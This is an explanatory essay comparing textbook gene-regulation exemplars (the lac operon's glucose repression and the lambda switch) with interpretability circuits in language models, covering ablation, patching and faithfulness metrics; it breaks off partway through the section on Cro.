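# Textbook Genetic Circuits and What They Warn About Exemplar Circuits in Neural Networks

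## What a circuit is in a cell and in a neural network

Molecular biologists teach how cells switch genes on and off through a few examples, chiefly the lac operon of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* and the genetic switch of phage lambda, a virus that infects *E. coli*. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, also rely on a few small examples, above all a circuit in the language model GPT-2 small that supplies the right name at the end of a sentence. The examples in both fields are cleaner than most of the systems they represent, and the question is what people who learn from them get wrong.

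The comparison with biology came from interpretability researchers. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that launched research on circuits in trained networks, proposed a "cellular biology of deep learning". It also took from systems biology the idea of a circuit motif, a wiring pattern that recurs across many networks. But circuits in cells and in neural networks are made of quite different things.

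### Switching a gene on and off

A gene is a stretch of DNA that holds the instructions for a product, usually a protein. To make the protein, a cell first copies the gene into RNA, a step called transcription. The enzyme RNA polymerase does the copying, starting from the promoter, a DNA sequence in front of the gene.

Making proteins that the cell does not need wastes energy, so bacteria control many of their genes at this step, using proteins that attach to the DNA near the promoter. An activator raises transcription, often by helping the polymerase to bind. A repressor lowers or stops it. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Gene Regulation in Bacteria* gives a plain version of the standard account, in which the repressor sits on a site called the operator and physically blocks the polymerase. Small molecules can bind to a repressor or an activator and change its shape, which changes how tightly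 it binds to the DNA. A sugar in the surroundings can affect a gene in this way. Bacteria often line up several genes with related jobs behind a single promoter, and these genes together with their control sites are called an operon.

Repressors and activators are themselves products of genes, and other proteins may control those genes. A gene regulatory circuit is a set of genes and proteins that switch one another on and off.

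Geneticists found out what each part does mostly by breaking the parts. A mutation changes the DNA sequence, and a knockout is a change that disables a whole gene. In an operon that a repressor normally keeps off, a mutation that destroys the promoter stops transcription under all conditions. A mutation that prevents the repressor from binding the operator makes transcription run all the time. Knocking out the repressor's gene has the same effect, so geneticists cannot tell from this result alone whether the operator is broken or the repressor is missing. To find out, they add a working copy of the repressor's gene elsewhere in the cell. This restores control in the knockout, because the new repressor can move through the cell to the intact operator, but not in the operator mutant, where the repressor still cannot bind.

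Indiana University's *Molecular Biology* credits the deciphering of the whole mechanism to bacterial mutants, and students still learn it through mutants. One aim of the chapter in Macmillan's *Regulation of Gene Expression in Bacteria and Their Viruses* is that students should be able to "predict the effect of mutations" in the parts of an operon. The taught account is therefore meant to provide predictions as well as describe the parts.

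### What happens inside a transformer

A transformer is the type of neural network behind current language models. Text enters it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. What comes out is a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next place in the text, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities. In between, the model holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes it through a stack of layers. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the work of one layer as a sum:

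$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is what the attention heads of that layer add, and $f_i^l$ is what its MLP block adds ("MLP" is short for multi-layer perceptron). The running total is the residual stream. Attention heads, several of them side by side in each layer, carry information from one token's position to another's. The MLP block works on each position separately and transforms what it finds there; Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, associate MLP blocks with the recall of facts as well. Since every component only adds to the stream, researchers can ask how much each one contributed to the final logits. (They have to treat a rescaling step between layers as fixed, which is roughly right for a given input.)

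Researchers usually measure those contributions by the logit difference. For the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", this is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A difference of 3 means that the model gives "Mary" about twenty times the probability of "John", since $e^3 \approx 20$. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer this measure to the alternatives. Components that merely promote names in general don't affect it, and it changes almost linearly with what each component adds, whereas the same addition can move a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. They also warn that if a run starts out favouring the wrong name, damage that flattens all the logits will raise the logit difference and look like an improvement.

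### Circuits, ablation and patching

A model's computational graph has a node for every component and an edge for every flow of information between components. A neural circuit is a subgraph proposed to produce a given behaviour. Olah and colleagues' nodes were features of an image-recognition network, such as detectors for curves at a certain angle. Researchers studying language models have more often used whole attention heads and MLP blocks as nodes.

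Rai and colleagues illustrate the idea with a circuit of two heads that continues repeated text. The input ends "Mr D urs ley was thin and bold. Mr D", and the next token should be "urs". An earlier head records, at the position of "urs", that the token before it was "D". A later head, the induction head, uses that record to find "urs" and raise its logit.

Researchers test such a proposal with ablation, an equivalent of the knockout. Ablation removes a component's contribution while the rest of the model runs as usual. Researchers can replace the component's output with zeros, with its average over many inputs, or with its value on another input. Zeros are the crudest choice, because an activation of zero isn't necessarily neutral for the rest of the model.

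The third option, activation patching, is more selective. Heimersheim and Nanda explain it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while replacing the output of one component, such as an MLP block, with the saved Louvre value. If the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark. The researcher repeats this for every component of interest. Both prompts have the same language and grammar, so patching parts of the model that handle only those should have no effect.

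That precision also limits patching, which can find only the components that deal with the difference between the two prompts. If the pair is "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", the method will find parts that distinguish the two people. It will miss any part that establishes that the answer should be a country, because that part does the same thing both times. Heimersheim and Nanda add that a patching result doesn't establish anything about behaviour outside the prompts in the experiment. A geneticist's knockout has a similar limit, because it is done in one strain on one growth medium.

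Once a researcher has a candidate circuit, the usual question is how much of the model's behaviour survives when everything else is gone. The name for that quantity is faithfulness. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that search for circuits, define it by a formula that amounts to this:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

$G$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated, and $m$ is the measure of performance, here the logit difference. Suppose the full model averages 3.5, the fully ablated model 0.5 and the circuit 2.9. Then

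$$f(C) = \frac{2.9 - 0.5}{3.5 - 0.5} = 0.8$$

and the circuit recovers 80% of the gap. A score of 0 means that it does no better than an empty circuit, and 1 means that it matches the full model.

A faithfulness score above 1 means the circuit outperforms the model it is supposed to explain, so a higher score is not always better. This can happen because some heads in real models push against the correct answer. If the researcher leaves one of them out of the circuit and the circuit's logit difference rises to 4.1, faithfulness becomes 1.2. Mueller and colleagues therefore split the measure in two. One version rewards high performance across many circuit sizes. The other measures how far faithfulness is from 1 in either direction, which suits someone who wants to explain the whole algorithm.

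The score also depends on how the researcher ablates. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) tried small, reasonable-looking variations in method and found that they often changed the scores significantly. A better score also doesn't reliably identify the better circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of circuits of the same size from the same discovery method and tested them on new inputs. In one set of tests, the worse circuit had the better faithfulness score in 13 to 24% of pairs, depending on the method. A faithfulness score of 0.8 therefore depends on the prompts and the ablation method as well as the circuit.

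### Necessity and sufficiency

Faithfulness tests whether a circuit is sufficient to do the job without the rest of the model. A knockout tests whether a part is necessary, meaning the job fails without it. Both fields need both tests, because neither result implies the other.

Heimersheim and Nanda show why with two components, A and B, that feed a third. If the output needs A *and* B, disrupting A alone breaks the behaviour, so A is necessary. But when both are disrupted, repairing A alone doesn't restore the behaviour, so A is not sufficient. If the output needs A *or* B, disrupting A alone changes nothing, because B still works, yet when both are disrupted, repairing A alone restores the behaviour. Likewise, if either of two repressors can keep a gene off in a cell, knocking out one leaves the gene off, and a geneticist who made only single knockouts would conclude that neither repressor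 matters.

Researchers can test a circuit in a neural network by ablating everything else or by ablating the circuit itself. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes the ideal result as a faithfulness of 1 for the circuit and a score of 0 for the network without it. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) reports the removal test separately because faithfulness measures how much performance a circuit can support, not how much the intact model depends on it. Other components may take over when the circuit is removed.

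The removal test is weaker evidence than it looks, though. *Query Circuits* (2025) found that removing a circuit made the model perform badly whichever search method had produced the circuit, including methods whose circuits could not reproduce the behaviour on their own. Removing a badly chosen set of connections can disrupt the computation about as much as removing the right one.

Biologists cannot run the sufficiency test in the same form, because a cell stripped of everything except one circuit would die. Instead, they can move parts of the circuit, for instance by putting its promoter and operator in front of an unrelated gene, and test whether that gene is then regulated in the same way.

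A sufficiency test can also mislead, by passing without a component that the circuit normally uses. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into a high logit for "Prize". If a researcher restores only the neuron's output in a disrupted run, "Prize" comes back without the head, because the restored value already contains the result of the head's work. Similarly, injecting a cell with finished RNA will yield the protein whatever has happened to the promoter, but this doesn't show that the promoter plays no part.

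According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in the behaviour. Components outside the circuit may handle unusual cases or make the computation more robust.

### Exemplars, and what counts as a distortion

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists learn their trade less from explicit rules than from model solutions to problems, which he called "exemplars". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, an exemplar suggests new puzzles, suggests how to approach them, and sets the standard for judging a proposed solution. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that students learn by doing textbook exercises, and later use an old solution as a template for a new problem that seems to resemble it. This process doesn't teach them how far the resemblance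 goes.

Olah and colleagues also drew on Kuhn in 2020, when they described interpretability as a field still without a paradigm, with no consensus on what to study, which methods to use or how to judge results. The task of supplying the right name, which researchers call indirect object identification, has since become a standard for judging results. Mueller and colleagues included it in their benchmark because so many people had already studied it. They balanced it with two tasks that had received little attention, explaining in a footnote that when everyone works on the same tasks, methods can improve on those tasks without improving on others.

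An exemplar has to leave things out to teach well. Elgin goes further in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (2022) and argues that scientists often *ought* to neglect detail, because too much of it hides the patterns that matter. So a textbook diagram is not flawed merely because it omits parts of the real cell. Critics of an exemplar need to say which kind of simplification is at fault.

On one account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science*, an abstraction leaves out some features of a system and describes the rest accurately. For example, a model of the solar system might give the planets' positions but ignore their colours. In an idealisation, modellers state something they know to be false because it is convenient, as when a physicist treats a sheet of ice as frictionless. Philosophers often call idealisation "distortion", but they don't mean this as a criticism.

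A narrower sense of "distortion" is more useful for judging exemplars. A simplification is a distortion if relying on it leads someone to wrongly predict the result of an experiment that the account claims to cover.

A recipe for boiled eggs shows the difference between abstraction, idealisation and distortion. Suppose the recipe is "Put a medium egg in boiling water for eight minutes and the yolk will be just set." Leaving out the colour of the shell and the material of the pan is abstraction, and neither omission affects the result. Treating all medium eggs as the same size and water as always boiling at 100°C is idealisation. Both assumptions are false even at sea level, because eggs and air pressure vary, but the errors there are too small to matter. In La Paz, about 3,600 metres up, water boils at roughly 88°C, and the yolk is still runny after eight minutes. The recipe is a distortion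 if it is presented as working in any kitchen, but not if it is limited to sea level, because the cook in La Paz is then using it outside its stated conditions.

The example also shows that omitting a fact can distort as badly as stating a false one. The recipe's false statement about temperature did no damage at sea level, but leaving out altitude spoiled the egg in La Paz, even though the instructions about eggs and pans could all have been accurate.

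Much therefore depends on what an account claims to cover, which can change as people retell it. A research paper may report a result for one strain of bacteria or one set of prompts, and a later summary may drop that condition. The summary is then the source of the distortion. There is less room to dispute that an account should make predictions. Genetics students have to predict what a mutation will do, and Olah and colleagues set a similar standard for neural networks, writing that someone who understands a circuit "should be able to predict what will change if you edit the weights". An account of a gene circuit is therefore tested by predicting how a mutant will behave in a stated growth medium, and an account of a neural circuit by predicting the effect of an ablation or edit on a stated set of prompts.

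## The lac operon and the missing account of glucose

*E. coli* can live on lactose, the sugar in milk, but it makes large amounts of the proteins needed to use it only when lactose is present and glucose is absent. The genes for these proteins are grouped in the lac operon. In *The lac Operon*, a 2024 article in the magazine *The Scientist*, Bradford describes the operon as a mainstay of biology lectures. Textbooks explain the effects of lactose and glucose separately. The lactose explanation has stood for more than sixty years, but the glucose explanation has failed several tests since the 1990s and still appears on teaching pages.

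### The model of 1961

François Jacob and Jacques Monod published their model of the *lac* operon in 1961. The operon has three genes. *lacZ* encodes β-galactosidase, the enzyme that splits lactose, and *lacY* encodes the permease, a membrane protein that lets lactose into the cell. The third gene, *lacA*, isn't relevant here. A separate gene, *lacI*, encodes the repressor, which the cell makes all the time.

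When there is no lactose, the repressor sits on the operator and keeps RNA polymerase from transcribing the genes. Occasionally a repressor comes off and the polymerase gets through before another one binds, so the cell always has a few molecules of permease and β-galactosidase. When lactose arrives, the permease lets some of it in, and the β-galactosidase turns part of that into a related sugar, allolactose. Allolactose binds to the repressor and changes its shape, so the repressor comes off the DNA. Biologists call a molecule that switches on an operon in this way an inducer. The cell then transcribes the operon and makes thousands of copies of the proteins. Once the lactose is gone, the allolactose disappears too, and the repressor returns to the operator.

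Some of these details came later. By Bradford's account, Jacob and Monod identified the promoter only in 1964, and another team identified allolactose as the natural inducer in 1972. The core of the model came from mutants. According to Macmillan's *Discovery of the lac System*, Jacob and Monod first found two classes of mutant that made the enzymes whether or not an inducer was present, one with a damaged operator and the other with a damaged *lacI*. They told the two apart by giving the cells a second, working copy of the region.

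In Macmillan's table of results for such strains, the bacteria grew on glycerol, with no glucose, and the inducer was IPTG, a synthetic molecule. Experiments of this kind show how the operon responds to an inducer, but not how glucose affects it.

### A second signal for glucose

When *E. coli* has both glucose and lactose, it grows on the glucose until that runs out, stops growing for a while, and then grows on the lactose. Monod called this pattern diauxie, or double growth. The 1961 model does not explain why the cells make hardly any β-galactosidase while the glucose lasts, even though lactose is available.

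The textbook explanation adds an activator, CRP (cAMP receptor protein), which many textbooks call CAP (catabolite activator protein). CRP can bind to the DNA beside the lac promoter only when it is carrying cyclic AMP (cAMP), a small signalling molecule. The cell has little cAMP when glucose is plentiful, so CRP stays off the DNA. When glucose runs low, cAMP rises and binds to CRP, and the pair attaches beside the promoter and helps the polymerase bind. ROTEL's *One promoter can be regulated by both activators and repressors*, an open textbook, has the heading "CAP is a glucose sensor".

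Together, the two mechanisms make an AND gate, a device whose output is on only if both of its inputs are. Lactose has to remove the repressor, and a shortage of glucose has to bring in the activator. Macmillan's *Catabolite Repression of the lac Operon* reports that a cell has two or three molecules of β-galactosidase when there is no lactose or when there is both lactose and glucose, and about 3,000 when there is lactose alone.

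### Tests of the cAMP explanation

Macmillan supports the role of cAMP with mutants. Cells that cannot make cAMP or lack CRP cannot switch on the operon. This shows that the operon needs cAMP, but not that glucose shuts the operon down by lowering cAMP. Glucose could shut it down some other way while the cell still has enough cAMP.

In *Mechanism responsible for glucose–lactose diauxie in Escherichia coli*, Inada, Kimata and Aiba (1996) tested whether a lack of cAMP keeps the operon off during the glucose phase. All three results went against the textbook account.

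| Experiment | Expected if glucose acts through cAMP | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Measure cAMP in both growth phases | Much less cAMP in the glucose phase | Similar levels in the glucose and lactose phases |
| Add cAMP while glucose is present | Glucose no longer represses the operon | Glucose still represses it |
| Inactivate the repressor | Glucose still represses the operon | Glucose no longer represses it |

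The repressor result is the most informative because it shows where the cause lies. In Bradford's diagram of a cell with both sugars, allolactose has already pulled the repressor off the operator, and expression is weak because CRP is missing from the DNA. If that were right, inactivating the repressor would make no difference. But it abolished the effect of glucose, so the repressor must have been on the operator during the glucose phase, despite the lactose outside the cell. Macmillan's numbers fit a bound repressor better than they fit the explanation beside them. If the repressor were off and the cell lacked only the activator, one would expect more β-galactosidase than in a cell with no lactose, but the count is the same two or three molecules.

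Inada and colleagues concluded that glucose keeps lactose out of the cell, an effect called inducer exclusion. Without lactose, the cell has no allolactose to remove the repressor.

A later study shows how much cAMP does contribute. Hermsen, Okano and colleagues (2015), in *A growth-rate composition formula for the growth of E. coli*, grew bacteria on single carbon sources and on pairs of them, always with IPTG to keep the repressor off the operator. That left cAMP and CRP as the main influence on how much β-galactosidase the cells made. The amount fell in a straight line as the growth rate $\lambda$ rose:

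$$E = E_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{\lambda_C}\right), \qquad \lambda_C \approx 1.16 \text{ per hour}$$

Their cells grew at 0.63 per hour on glycerol and 0.85 on glucose. On the line, these rates correspond to about 46% of maximum expression on glycerol and 27% on glucose, a 1.7-fold difference. The repression that textbooks attribute to cAMP is several hundredfold.

From the same measurements, Hermsen and colleagues found that the activator, CAP, responds to the total flow of carbon into the cell, whatever its source, rather than to glucose specifically. On a mixture of glycerol and oxaloacetate, without glucose, the cells grew at 0.93 per hour, faster than on glucose alone. By the formula, expression is then about 20% of the maximum, lower than on glucose. A student who had learned that CAP responds to glucose would expect expression to be higher without it.

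This also explains why Inada and colleagues found similar cAMP levels in the glucose and lactose phases. *E. coli* grows nearly as fast on lactose as on glucose, so a signal that follows total carbon flow should hardly change between them.

Hermsen and colleagues then asked how far cAMP alone could explain growth on two carbon sources. Suppose that each source has its own set of enzymes, that all the sets shrink along the same straight line as growth speeds up, and that nothing else regulates them. If the cells grow at rates $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ on the separate sources, then on both together they should grow at

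$$\lambda_{12} = \frac{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 - 2\lambda_1\lambda_2/\lambda_C}{1 - \lambda_1\lambda_2/\lambda_C^2}$$

For glycerol (0.63) and succinate (0.46), the formula gives a growth rate of 0.75, and the measured rate was 0.73. For glucose (0.85) and maltose (0.67), it gives 0.93, but the cells grew at 0.84, no faster than on glucose alone. The formula fails for this pair because glucose also blocks the uptake of maltose, in addition to lowering cAMP. The experiment did not include lactose, but glucose blocks its uptake in a similar way.

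Some evidence supports the textbook account. Agnès Ullmann and Monod reported in 1968 that adding cAMP abolished diauxie on glucose and lactose, and on two other pairs of sugars. This is hard to reconcile with the repression that Inada and colleagues still saw after adding cAMP. The two teams may have measured different things, since a culture could lose the pause in its growth while glucose still repressed the enzyme. *Catabolite repression by glucose 6-phosphate, gluconate and lactose in Escherichia coli* (Hogema, Arents and colleagues, 1997) traced repression by some carbon sources other than glucose to lowered levels of cAMP and CRP. So the textbook mechanism does repress genes, but it isn't the main reason glucose shuts down the lac operon.

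### From a twofold effect to a several-hundredfold one

Inducer exclusion works through EIIA^Glc, a protein in the machinery that brings glucose into the cell. While glucose is coming in, EIIA^Glc binds to the lactose permease and blocks it, but the block is weak. Aggarwal (2018), in the doctoral thesis *Studies on the mechanism of glucose-mediated repression of the lac operon*, puts the total repression by glucose at more than 600-fold, while exclusion reduces uptake only about twofold in cells that make the permease all the time.

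One possible explanation was that exclusion might be much stronger in cells with fewer permeases, since each molecule of EIIA^Glc would have fewer to block. Aggarwal and Narang (2019), in *Deconstructing glucose-mediated catabolite repression of the lac operon of Escherichia coli*, measured exclusion in partially induced cells and found that it reduced permease activity by no more than sixfold.

They then noticed that researchers take such measurements in cells treated with chloramphenicol, an antibiotic that stops cells from making protein, so the number of permeases in the cell cannot change. When Aggarwal and Narang left out the antibiotic and added glucose to cells growing on glycerol and TMG, a synthetic inducer that enters through the permease, expression of the operon fell 900-fold.

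Their explanation is positive feedback. The permease lets in the inducer, and the inducer causes the cell to make more permease. When glucose blocks some permeases, less inducer gets in, so the cell makes fewer new permeases and even less inducer gets in. Meanwhile, growth and division dilute the existing permeases. Chloramphenicol breaks this loop, leaving only the direct effect of the block.

A small model shows how a loop can turn a twofold effect into a much larger one. The numbers in it are illustrative and do not come from fitting data. Let $E$ be the amount of permease in the cell, on a scale where 1 is roughly the maximum, and let $p$ be how well each permease works, with $p = 1$ when there is no glucose. The amount of inducer inside the cell is then proportional to $pE$. At a steady level of expression,

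$$E = 0.01 + \frac{(pE)^2}{0.16 + (pE)^2}$$

The 0.01 is the leak through the repressor. The fraction is the response to the inducer. It starts small, rises steeply, and then levels off.

With $p = 1$, an induced cell settles at about $E = 0.82$. If glucose halves the uptake per permease, so that $p = 0.5$, putting 0.82 into the right-hand side gives 0.52. With chloramphenicol, the permease level would stay at 0.82, and a researcher would measure a twofold drop in uptake. In a growing cell, the permease level falls towards 0.52, which lets in even less inducer. Putting 0.52 back into the equation gives 0.31, and repeating the step gives 0.14, 0.04, 0.012 and finally 0.010. The twofold drop in uptake per permease therefore reduces expression about 80-fold.

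The drop is also sudden. At $p = 0.8$ the cell can still hold $E$ at about 0.60, but at $p = 0.78$ $E$ falls to 0.01. Extrapolating from the measured effect of mild exclusion would miss this collapse.

A steep response without any loop could explain some of the 900-fold repression, but not all of it. If expression rises with the square of the inducer concentration, as it does at the low end of this model, a sixfold drop in uptake could cut expression by up to 36-fold. The comparison between the experiments is imperfect, since Aggarwal and Narang measured uptake in one and expression in the other.

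The model has a second solution at $p = 1$, near $E = 0.011$. A cell that starts there has too few permeases to start the loop, and it stays off in a medium where an induced cell stays on. Two cells with the same genes in the same medium can therefore behave differently because of their histories. This is called bistability, and it occurs in real cells, though not in all media. *Bistability of the lac operon during growth of Escherichia coli on lactose* (2007) reports that early and later studies both found it in cells growing on succinate with TMG, but not in cells growing on lactose alone. Their results differed for lactose with glucose. The effect disappears in cells without permease, as expected if the permease closes the loop.

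So the model fits TMG better than lactose, and some researchers doubted that there is any positive feedback on lactose at all. Their reason is that the operon makes β-galactosidase as well as permease, and β-galactosidase destroys lactose and allolactose. Let $A$ be the amount of allolactose in the cell. In simplified form, the cell gains it at a rate $aE$, because more permease means more lactose coming in. It breaks it down at a rate $bEA$ and loses it through the membrane at a rate $kA$. When gains and losses balance,

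$$A = \frac{aE}{bE + k}$$

If breakdown is much faster than leakage, $A$ is close to $a/b$ however much permease there is, so the cell has no feedback. If leakage is faster, $A$ is close to $aE/k$ and rises with $E$, so the loop works as it does with TMG.

Aggarwal found that allolactose leaks out of the cells so fast that it builds up in the medium and obscures the small amount inside. But the rate of leakage reflects the concentration in the cell, so it can be used to measure allolactose indirectly. By this measure, allolactose rose together with β-galactosidase as the operon switched on. When glucose was present as well as lactose, Aggarwal and Narang found that allolactose and β-galactosidase fell together, as they would if the loop were running in reverse.

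This is good evidence for feedback on lactose, but it is indirect and comes from one laboratory. Aggarwal also built a reactor that washed the allolactose away quickly, to measure the amount inside cells directly. The errors were still around 50%, and Aggarwal estimated that the washing would have to be about twice as fast to give acceptable data. The evidence that neither cAMP nor exclusion alone can account for the size of the repression is stronger than the evidence that feedback supplies all of the difference.

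### Monod's inhibition and Lwoff's quotation

The question of how glucose acts is older than the operon model. Blaiseau and Holmes (2021), in *Diauxic Inhibition*, examined Monod's 1941 doctoral thesis and his later papers and found that he worked on this question throughout his career.

Monod came across diauxie while growing bacteria on pairs of sugars, starting with sucrose and dextrin. He sorted the sugars into A sugars, such as glucose, which the bacteria used first, and B sugars, which they used only after the A sugar was gone. When he changed the proportions of the two sugars, the first rise in the growth curve varied with the amount of A and the later rise with the amount of B.

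One existing explanation was "enzymatic adaptation", now called induction. Bacteria make certain enzymes only when the relevant sugar is present, and making them takes time, which would account for the pause. Monod tested this idea by growing bacteria on the B sugar beforehand. If adaptation fully explained the pause, these cells should not have paused. They still showed diauxie, although less strongly. Cells already growing on B stopped using it when he added A, and a short time on A undid their adaptation. He called the adaptive hypothesis "powerless" to explain everything he saw, and concluded that the A sugar suppresses the enzymes for the B sugar.

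He then tried to work out how. In 1953 he and Melvin Cohn suggested that glucose prevents inducers from getting into the cell, which is very close to what biologists now call inducer exclusion. Three years later Frederick Neidhardt and Boris Magasanik showed that glucose did not stop the uptake of galactose in *Aerobacter aerogenes*, and Monod moved on to another hypothesis. Their result counted against his idea even though it came from a different sugar in a different species, and the idea turned out to be partly right for lactose in *E. coli*.

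In 1961 Magasanik grouped diauxie with many other effects of glucose under the name "catabolite repression" and proposed a single general mechanism for them. That same year Monod and Jacob tentatively concluded from experiments on lac mutants that glucose acted through genes outside the operon. This seems to contradict Inada and colleagues' finding that glucose has no effect without the repressor. But Hermsen and colleagues' measurements show that cells without a working repressor still make somewhat less β-galactosidase on glucose than on a slower carbon source. Experiments on such mutants can therefore detect an effect of glucose, even if most of the effect in normal cells depends on the repressor.

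Work in 1968, some of it from Monod's own laboratory, linked cAMP to catabolite repression, and the receptor protein was discovered in 1970. These findings gave catabolite repression the molecular mechanism that students learn. Monod did not think it was complete. In a 1976 paper, published after his death, he, Ullmann and Françoise Tillier questioned whether cAMP was the only regulator and described a partly purified substance that also repressed several operons.

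The usual history of the operon leaves out most of this, and Blaiseau and Holmes think an altered quotation is partly responsible. In his Nobel lecture, Monod recalled showing his diauxic growth curve to his mentor André Lwoff in December 1940. Lwoff said it might have to do with enzymatic adaptation. Monod told his audience that Lwoff was right, that diauxie was a case of the "glucose effect", and that since that day "all my scientific activity has been devoted to the study of this phenomenon". When Lwoff quoted the sentence in his 1977 obituary of Monod, he replaced "this phenomenon" with "enzymatic adaptation". Several historians have since repeated Lwoff's version, in which the growth curve led Monod to study adaptation.

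Blaiseau and Holmes suggest, among other motives for the changed quotation, that the path from adaptation to the operon was easier to explain without inhibition. They take "this phenomenon" to mean diauxie, including its inhibitory side, and the preceding sentences support that reading. But the case is less clear-cut than this suggests. Monod used the term "adaptation" himself in the title of his published lecture, "From Enzymatic Adaptation to Allosteric Transitions". Lwoff also did not hide the disagreement, since the obituary records Monod's objection that the curve showed an inhibition rather than an adaptation. It is hard to establish whether the altered sentence misled later historians or only matched what they already believed. Either way, the history that most readers meet covers the part of the problem Monod solved, from adaptation to the repressor, and omits the part about glucose,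 which he left unsolved.

### What holds and what misleads

The textbook account of the repressor, operator and inducer is sound. A student who has learned it can predict what a cell with a broken *lacI* or operator will do in a medium without glucose, and what adding a second copy of either will change. The account is also right that the operon needs cAMP and CRP, since mutants without them cannot switch it on.

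The AND gate correctly predicts that normal cells in the usual media will have high expression with lactose alone, and low expression with glucose alone, both sugars or neither. A student could answer any question about those four cases without discovering that the explanation is wrong. The AND gate fails when someone alters the circuit's parts, because glucose acts mainly by reducing lactose uptake, which keeps the repressor on the DNA. The student will predict weak expression in a mutant that lacks the repressor and is given both sugars, but glucose no longer represses the operon in that mutant. This error makes the textbook account of glucose a distortion and not just a simplification. It also falls within the scope of the account, because these chapters set out to teach students to predict the effects of mutations.

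The account of lactose contains a smaller distortion. Allolactose, which β-galactosidase makes from lactose, binds to the repressor, but UMBC's teaching page *Two styles of transcriptional control of the lac operon* describes lactose itself as binding. This makes no difference for a normal cell, but it changes the prediction for a mutant without β-galactosidase. If lactose itself bound to the repressor, the mutant should still respond to lactose by making permease, but because it can't turn lactose into allolactose, lactose should leave its operon off.

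The teaching material already contains much of what a better account of glucose needs. UMBC describes the feedback loop in which new permease lets in more lactose and keeps the operon on, but only as part of the response to lactose. Macmillan mentions in one sentence that bacteria can exclude lactose from the cell, then explains the effect of glucose through cAMP. In 2018 Aggarwal wrote that textbooks had begun to acknowledge that the known mechanisms were too weak to explain the repression. Bradford's 2024 article corrects one simplification, the usual drawing with a single operator, but explains the effect of glucose by cAMP alone.

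## The lambda switch and the disputed role of Cro

The lambda switch has a more complicated history than the lac operon. Several experiments cast doubt on the textbook account of Cro, one of the switch's two proteins, and a more precise experiment later restored some of that account.

### Infection, dormancy and induction

Phage lambda can multiply in *E. coli* in two ways. On the lytic path, it copies itself inside the bacterium and bursts the cell after about an hour, releasing around 100 new phages. On the lysogenic path, it inserts its DNA into the bacterium's chromosome and keeps most of its genes off, and the bacterium copies the phage DNA along with its own whenever it divides. Biologists call the dormant phage DNA a prophage, and a bacterium that carries one a lysogen. If ultraviolet light or something else damages the lysogen's DNA, the prophage enters the lytic path, a process called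 induction.

Lambda can therefore enter the lytic path either from a fresh infection or from a prophage that has been dormant for many generations. Cro matters in different ways in the two cases.

A prophage in an undamaged cell hardly ever becomes active. *Single-cell Analysis of Lambda Immunity Regulation* (Bæk, Svenningsen and colleagues, 2003) reports a rate of less than once per million cell generations in bacteria without RecA, a protein needed for the response to DNA damage. Even that rate overstates how often an intact switch fails. The team tested 30 phages released from these bacteria, and all 30 were poor at making the protein that maintains dormancy, because the phages had been released by mutations rather than by failures of an intact switch.

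### The textbook switch

The repressor CI (read "C-one") maintains dormancy, and Cro works against it. Their genes, *cI* and *cro*, lie side by side, and RNA polymerase reads them in opposite directions from two promoters whose starting points are 82 base pairs apart. PRM is the promoter for *cI*, and PR is the promoter for *cro* and the genes behind it. The same stretch of DNA has three binding sites, OR1, OR2 and OR3. Both proteins can bind to all three, but CI binds most tightly to OR1 and least tightly to OR3, while Cro binds most tightly to OR3.

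| Site | Effect of CI | Effect of Cro |
|---|---|---|
| OR1 and OR2 | Blocks PR and activates PRM | Weakly represses PR |
| OR3 | Represses PRM, but only when CI is plentiful | Represses PRM |

In a lysogen, CI sits on OR1 and OR2, where it keeps *cro* off and stimulates its own production. DNA damage activates RecA, which causes CI to break in two. Once enough CI is gone, the polymerase can start transcribing from PR, and the cell makes Cro. Cro then binds to OR3 and blocks PRM, so the cell stops making CI. Each protein represses the gene for the other, an arrangement engineers have since copied in synthetic toggle switches.

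The disputed claim is that the last step, Cro's repression of PRM, makes the move out of dormancy irreversible. On the textbook account, it does so because the cell can no longer make the CI it would need to go back. ROTEL's *One transcription factor can be both an activator and repressor* describes Cro as blocking *cI* in this way, so that the phage transcribes either its lytic or its lysogenic genes. A figure caption in Macmillan's *The lysogenic-versus-lytic cycle is determined by repressor occupancy on the OR operators* applies the same mechanism "on induction or in the lytic cycle". A student would therefore predict that a phage whose Cro cannot repress PRM will have trouble growing lytically after both infection and induction.

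### Another route from Cro to CI

Biologists have long known that Cro can block CI production. Echols, Green and colleagues (1973), in *Role of the cro gene in bacteriophage λ development*, infected bacteria carrying a defective prophage that constantly produced Cro. The infecting phage could not start making CI at a substantial rate and tended to follow the lytic path.

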